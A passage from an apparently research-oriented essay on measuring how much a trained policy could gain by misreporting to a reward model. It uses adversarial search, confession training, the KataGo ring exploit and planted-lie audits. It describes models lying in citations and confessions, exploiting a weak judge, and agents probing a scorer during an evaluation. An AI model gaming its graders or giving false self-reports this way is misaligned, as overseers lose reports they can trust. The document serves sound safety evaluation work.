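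These are gains from misreporting, but the reward is a hand-written formula, not a learned reward model, and it uses the correct answers and the annotators' notes. The baseline may also be too low, because Liu and colleagues compared each false citation with the one the agent had actually given, which may not have been the best of the passages it had retrieved. If the agent could have cited a better passage honestly, the gain from lying is smaller than 0.814. The gain could also be larger if a false citation they didn't try would have scored higher.

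They also trained policies on the original reward and on the version with the penalty of 1.2. The policy trained on the original reward gave no false citations of this kind in 3,840 test answers, even though some would have raised its reward. The policy trained with the penalty gave seven. That is too few to conclude that the penalty did harm, especially with only one training run for each reward. The penalty had little chance to affect training, because it applied to only 18 of the 58,368 answers sampled during training. In two of the seven groups of answers where it applied, every answer received it, so subtracting the group's mean removed it.

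### Paying a model to confess

OpenAI has tried a reward meant only for honest self-report, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The model first answers the user, then writes a separate confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

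In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model admitted it had not followed the instruction.

The separation removes one reason to lie. Suppose the confession earns 1 if the judge believes it and 0 otherwise. The judge believes an honest admission with probability h and a false denial with probability f. If admitting a fault also lowered the reward for the main answer by m, the gain from a denial would be

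f − h + m.

With h = 0.95, f = 0.30 and m = 1, lying would gain 0.35. Separating the two rewards sets m to zero, so lying would lose 0.65. But separation does not change f, so a denial that the judge believes 99% of the time would still gain 0.04.

OpenAI has a second argument for why f should be low. The judge often has no independent record of whether the model followed its instructions, so it rewards accounts that come with evidence. A true account is generally easier to support than an invented one, which has to be coherent and get past the judge. OpenAI calls this a key assumption. The assumption is plausible for most lies a model would try, but ε depends on the most convincing lie.

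OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it did nothing wrong. The share of its misbehaviour that went unconfessed therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it misbehaved in 60%.

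According to OpenAI, almost all of these failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. The rate of deliberate misreporting in these tests may therefore have been well below 4.4%.

OpenAI also trained a model using a weaker model to judge both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to write answers that exploited the judge. The weak judge rated them as more accurate, while a stronger judge rated them as less accurate. But the confessions became more honest, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly every failure to follow instructions.

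This result could mean that even the weak judge scored honest confessions higher than any denial, or that some denial would have scored higher but the model never found it. The policies that Cundy and Gleave trained with accurate lie detectors stayed mostly honest, even though undetected lies would have earned more reward under the labelling rule.

OpenAI's post doesn't report the highest reward a false confession could get. To measure it, a tester would need answers known to break an instruction, and would have to search for both the highest-scoring denial and the highest-scoring admission. The weak judge would be a good one to test first, because the model had already learned to write answers that exploit it.

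## How reliable is an estimate obtained by adversarial search?

A search that finds a profitable lie gives a lower bound on the misreporting gain, provided the score and the label are right. If the search finds nothing, the gain could still be any size, because a better search might succeed. Ruling out a larger gain requires a certified upper bound or a check of every possible answer.

With written answers, even the lower bound on the gain from lying can turn out to be too high, because the tester also has to search for the best truthful answer. Suppose a lie scores 0.5 more than the best truthful answer she has found so far. If she later finds a truthful answer that scores 0.4 more than that one, the measured gain drops to 0.1.

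An estimate from adversarial search will be too low if the search for lies is weak, the deviation set omits the highest-scoring lies, or the test uses too few prompts to include those where lying gains the most. It will be too high if the scores are noisy, some answers counted as lies are true, or the search for truthful answers is less thorough than the search for lies.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

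Researchers who build game-playing programs have faced the same problem for years in measuring a program's exploitability, which is how much more a perfect opponent could win against it than against a perfect player. Like the misreporting gain, exploitability is a maximum over all possible responses to something fixed. Calculating it exactly means going through every position in the game, which nobody can do for chess or Go.

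Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues replaced the perfect opponent with a learned one in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). They froze the program under test and trained a neural network to beat it, combining the network with a search through possible continuations. In two games small enough to solve, Liar's Dice and a miniature poker, this opponent achieved 86% to 97% of the exact value.

They also tried a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em, using three crude strategies whose exploitability they could work out on paper. They compared their method with local best response, an older poker search that looks only a short way ahead and assumes the other player will keep calling.

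| Strategy under attack | Share found by the learned opponent | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Moves at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of the exploitability in a case where the other found nearly all of it. Both results are lower bounds, so a tester can take the higher one, which here is never below 98.9% of the exploitability.

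Timbers and colleagues point out that local best response sometimes finds a smaller gain when it has more bet sizes to choose from. The true maximum can't fall when options are added, so the search must have got worse. The same check works for a reward model. If a tester widens the deviation set and the gain she finds goes down, the second search has missed a better deviation.

The chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues shows that a search can miss a weakness that exists. They trained an opponent to beat their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. The opponent beat a copy saved after 50,000 training steps, but not the copies saved after 100,000 steps or more. Repeat runs gave similar results. Yet even with its full look-ahead, the finished program could beat the chess engine Stockfish only up to level 5, so it was far from unbeatable. Timbers and colleagues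 think that the learned opponent never won a first game and so had nothing to learn from. If so, the repeat runs agreed because they all failed for the same reason.

In Go, the learned opponent won, but its wins depended on the scoring rules. It got the program to pass while dead stones were still on the board. Human players would have removed those stones and given the game to the program, whereas most computer rules count them. The exploit worked under the software's rules, but it doesn't show a weakness at Go as people play it. A tester can likewise find a weakness in a reward model that isn't there if her definition of a lie includes answers that nobody would call dishonest.

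### The ring of stones that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without look-ahead, by inducing KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

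They repeated the search on the repaired program, with about a hundred times as much computing as before. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and captured it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without look-ahead. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. Amateurs can beat this adversary, so it wins only because of a specific flaw in KataGo. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw, so heavy ordinary use is evidently a poor substitute for a search.

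KataGo's developers began to include such rings in its training in December 2022. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained networks. After the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of its games against the same network, even when the network examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developers' continued training on ring positions. By the end of 2023, this had produced a network that never lost to the original adversary, but the adversary won 92% of its games after retraining with 8% of the compute used for the defence. Another defence was a new Go program built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

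For the remaining defence, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The new adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, so the defended program looked fairly safe. But the adversary from round nine beat all the earlier versions of the program. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three programs were no more robust than the others, and that the adversaries trained against them had got stuck. If they had stopped after round eight, they would have wrongly reported that the defence worked.

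Another adversary trained against the final program started from a much earlier stage of training and had seen none of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but its win rate levelled off at 4% when the program examined 4,096. The round-nine adversary won 42% of its games even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move, so the 4% plateau was not the limit of what an adversary could achieve.

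KataGo has since adopted transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The 78% result suggests that this change alone won't remove the weakness.

Other games give similar results. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. Each agent faced only one such training run, so some of the gap may be due to chance in training. Such results are a reason not to infer a small misreporting gain from a good benchmark ranking, and to name estimates carefully. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an opponent until it stops improving and calls its success rate the "estimated exploitability", although it is only a lower bound.

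Searching a reward model is easier than playing Go in one respect, because every answer gets a score immediately. The scores show whether the search is improving long before it finds a profitable lie, so it is less likely to stall for lack of a first success. But the search also depends on someone labelling the lies correctly, whereas a Go adversary can make any legal move.

### When luck picks the winner

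A frozen reward model always gives the same text the same score. A high score counts towards the gain even if it is undeserved, because the policy would receive it in training too. Noise matters when the score is partly random, as when a language-model judge samples its reasoning or developers pick a grader at random.

Suppose 1,000 lies are equally good, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 1.6 above the average by luck alone. Scoring the winner again with fresh draws removes this bias. One fresh score is typically off by about 0.5, but the average of 25 is off by only about 0.1. The tester has to exclude the original score from that average because it was selected partly by luck.

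In practice, some lies really are better than others. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner will appear to be about 2.3 above the average, and half of that will be noise. Scoring the winner afresh would correct the figure to about 1.15. But the best of the 1,000 lies is really about 1.6 above the average, so the corrected estimate is too low because noise made the search pick the wrong lie. A tester can recover part of the difference by rescoring the top 50 candidates, choosing the best of those, and then scoring that one afresh.

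If the search for lies is as thorough as the search for truthful answers, their biases are equal and cancel in the average gain from lying, but not in the largest gain over many prompts. Suppose lying gains nothing on any of 500 prompts, and each prompt has 1,000 lies and 1,000 truthful answers, all equally good and scored with the same noise as before. On some prompts, the highest-scoring lie will beat the highest-scoring truthful answer by a wide margin by chance, and the largest apparent gain will be about 0.85.

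Wrong labels are harder to correct, because a judge that mislabels an answer once will probably mislabel it again. Suppose truthful answers to a prompt have an average score of 3 and lies an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Among 1,000 of each, the best truthful answer scores about 4.6 and the best lie about 2.6, so lying lowers the best score by 2.0. If the judge mislabels 2% of the truthful answers as lies, the best of those 20 scores about 3.9 and is counted as the best lie, so lying seems to lower the best score by only 0.7.

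Random mistakes at this rate are unlikely to turn the loss into a gain, because the other 980 truthful answers will usually include one that scores higher. But mistakes that become more common as the score rises can turn it into one. For example, if the reward model scores confident answers higher and the judge treats confidence as overstatement, the judge will put the highest-scoring truthful answers in the wrong group, and the tester will report a gain where there is none.

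A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the highest-scoring answers a search finds. The MASK benchmark's automated labels mostly agreed with human labels, but the answers being labeled had not been selected for high scores. If human checkers find that a supposed lie is true, the tester should move it to the truthful group, where it may raise the baseline, and have them check the next-highest-scoring supposed lie.

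### What it means to find nothing

If a tester searches 300 randomly chosen prompts for a profitable lie and finds none, she can be 95% confident that her search would succeed on less than about 1% of prompts. The calculation is the same one used for the false citations in HERALD.

This requires independent draws from the prompts that the developers will use in training. If she wrote 30 questions and phrased each in ten ways, the phrasings of a question will probably succeed or fail together. She then has closer to 30 independent results than 300, and the limit rises to about 10%.

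Even if the 1% figure is sound, a training run with 50,000 prompts could include up to 500 on which this search would have found a profitable lie, and the figure does not limit how profitable those lies are.

More importantly, the 1% limit depends on the search as well as the reward model. Suppose a profitable lie exists for a share t of prompts, and the search finds it in a fraction d of those cases. The tester has shown only that t × d is below 1%. If d is 20%, t could be as high as 5%. If d is 1%, t could be anything up to 100%, so she has learned nothing from the 300 prompts about how common profitable lies are.

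A failed adversarial search may reveal little about whether a different adversary would succeed. The first adversary tested against the Go program KataGo lost 1,000 games in a row, which put that adversary's chance of winning below 0.3% at 95% confidence, but the next adversary won every game against the same program.

### Can a tester predict what a larger search would find?

If the measured gain keeps growing with the search budget, a tester may want to extrapolate the curve instead of running a larger search. In the invented coding-assistant example, the matched gain was 0.2 with 100 answers of each kind and 0.5 with 1,000. If every tenfold increase adds another 0.3, a million answers would give a gain of 1.4. If the scores instead follow a normal distribution, whose best values rise by less with each tenfold increase, the same two points give a forecast of about 1.2, which is close enough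 to 1.4 for the forecasts to be useful.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives this kind of forecast a firmer basis. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can forecast the behaviour over up to a thousand times more queries.

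A tester could apply the same idea to gains on different prompts. Suppose the largest gain among 500 prompts is 2.6 and, near the top, the share of prompts with at least a given gain falls tenfold for each 0.4 increase in that gain. The largest gain among 500,000 prompts, which is 1,000 times as many, should then be about 2.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.8.

All these forecasts assume that the larger search will find more of what the smaller one found. Suppose one lie in 100,000 contains a phrase that raises its score by 10. A sample of 1,000 lies has only a 1% chance of including one, so the curve up to that point will almost always look the same whether or not the phrase exists. No method of fitting the curve can detect the phrase from a sample that doesn't include it.

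Such jumps do occur, and not only as the number of samples grows. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish whose score jumped only near its full length, which nobody could have predicted from the shorter versions. A flat curve is no more reliable than a smooth one, because different search settings can still reveal a much larger gain, as they did in one auction that You and colleagues tested.

Extrapolating from a rising curve therefore gives good evidence that the true gain is larger than the measured one, but a curve that has levelled off is only weak evidence that it isn't.

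### Could the policy search harder than the tester?

A tester who scores 1,000 lies for each of 500 prompts has examined 500,000 lies, while the GRPO runs of Cundy and Gleave lasted 150,000 episodes. By this count the tester has searched more than the policy, but the count understates the policy's search because training builds on what earlier episodes found.

Suppose the best lie has three unusual features, each of which appears independently in one answer out of a hundred. All three appear together in only one answer out of a million, so a tester who samples from the original policy will probably never see them together. But if each feature raises the score by itself, a policy in training can learn them one at a time. It will produce the first within a few hundred answers, and once that feature is common, it will produce the first and second together within a few hundred more. It can also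 apply a trick it learned on one prompt to thousands of others.

The tester can respond by training a search policy of her own. To match the real training run, it should start from the same model, get at least as many updates, and have no KL penalty. This could take about as much compute as the training run it is meant to check. Her search does have an advantage, because she can instruct her policy to lie from the beginning, whereas the real policy may start out mostly honest and spend little of its training exploring lies. If the developers later use the same reward model for a longer run or a more capable policy, they will need a new search.

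The comparison also assumes that the policy searches only by trial and error. A policy that can work out what its scorer rewards may directly choose a lie that neither sampling nor gradual training would find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents which attacked the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

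### Ways to test the search itself

Interpreting any null result requires knowing d, the fraction of profitable lies that the search finds, but the result itself doesn't provide it. One way to estimate d is to plant lies with a known gain. A colleague secretly adds a rule to the reward, such as 3 extra points for any answer that falsely claims an independent auditor confirmed the result. The colleague then scores one such answer and the best known truthful answer. The difference between the scores is the minimum gain that a successful search should report. The tester searches without knowing the rule.

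If the colleague finds 18 of 20 planted lies, the 95% lower limit on the detection rate d is about 72%. If the search also finds no profitable lies on 300 prompts, the share of prompts with one is at most 1%/0.72, or about 1.4%, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. She should also vary how rare the planted lies are, from those that appear in one in a hundred of the policy's answers to those that would appear in one in a million, because a search that finds every common lie may still miss the rarest.

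The 1.4% figure holds only if the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones. People plant the flaws they can think of, and nobody had thought of the ring of stones. Failing to find planted flaws is therefore more informative than finding them.

Comparing different searches can help estimate how many unplanned lies they all missed. Suppose best-of-n sampling finds a profitable lie on 40 prompts and guided rewriting finds one on 30, with 24 prompts in common. Rewriting has then found 60% of the prompts that sampling found. If it finds 60% of all such prompts, there are about 30/0.6 = 50 of them. The two searches together have found 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If the searches had only six prompts in common, the estimate would have been 200 prompts, of which they would have found just 64.

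This calculation assumes that the searches succeed or fail independently. If both favour the easy prompts, they will overlap too much and the estimate of what is missing will be too small. The chess experiment was an extreme case because it repeated one method, which missed the same things each time. Searches that differ in their starting points and in how they propose changes give better evidence, as the two poker methods did. Likewise, finding that ten times the budget adds almost nothing is stronger evidence when several different searches have levelled off at the same gain.

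The most direct way to check a search is to test it on a case small enough to solve exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear programming to find perfect opponents in small games, so its exploitability figures contain no search error. In auctions, Curry and colleagues' exact solver showed how much gradient ascent had missed. For a reward model, the tester could use the forecasting format with 404 possible replies. She can score all of them, then run her usual search limited to, for example, 50 replies and see how close it comes to the true maximum.

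A good result on a case this small doesn't show that the search will work on larger ones. The method that found at least 86% of the exact value in miniature games found no exploit in the later versions of the chess program. A tester can learn more by making the exact case harder in stages. If the policy can add any combination of ten optional sentences, the 404 replies become 404 × 2¹⁰ = 413,696, which she can still score in full. Further additions would show at what size the search begins to miss the best lie, though the largest case she can check will still be far smaller than the set of answers a policy can write.
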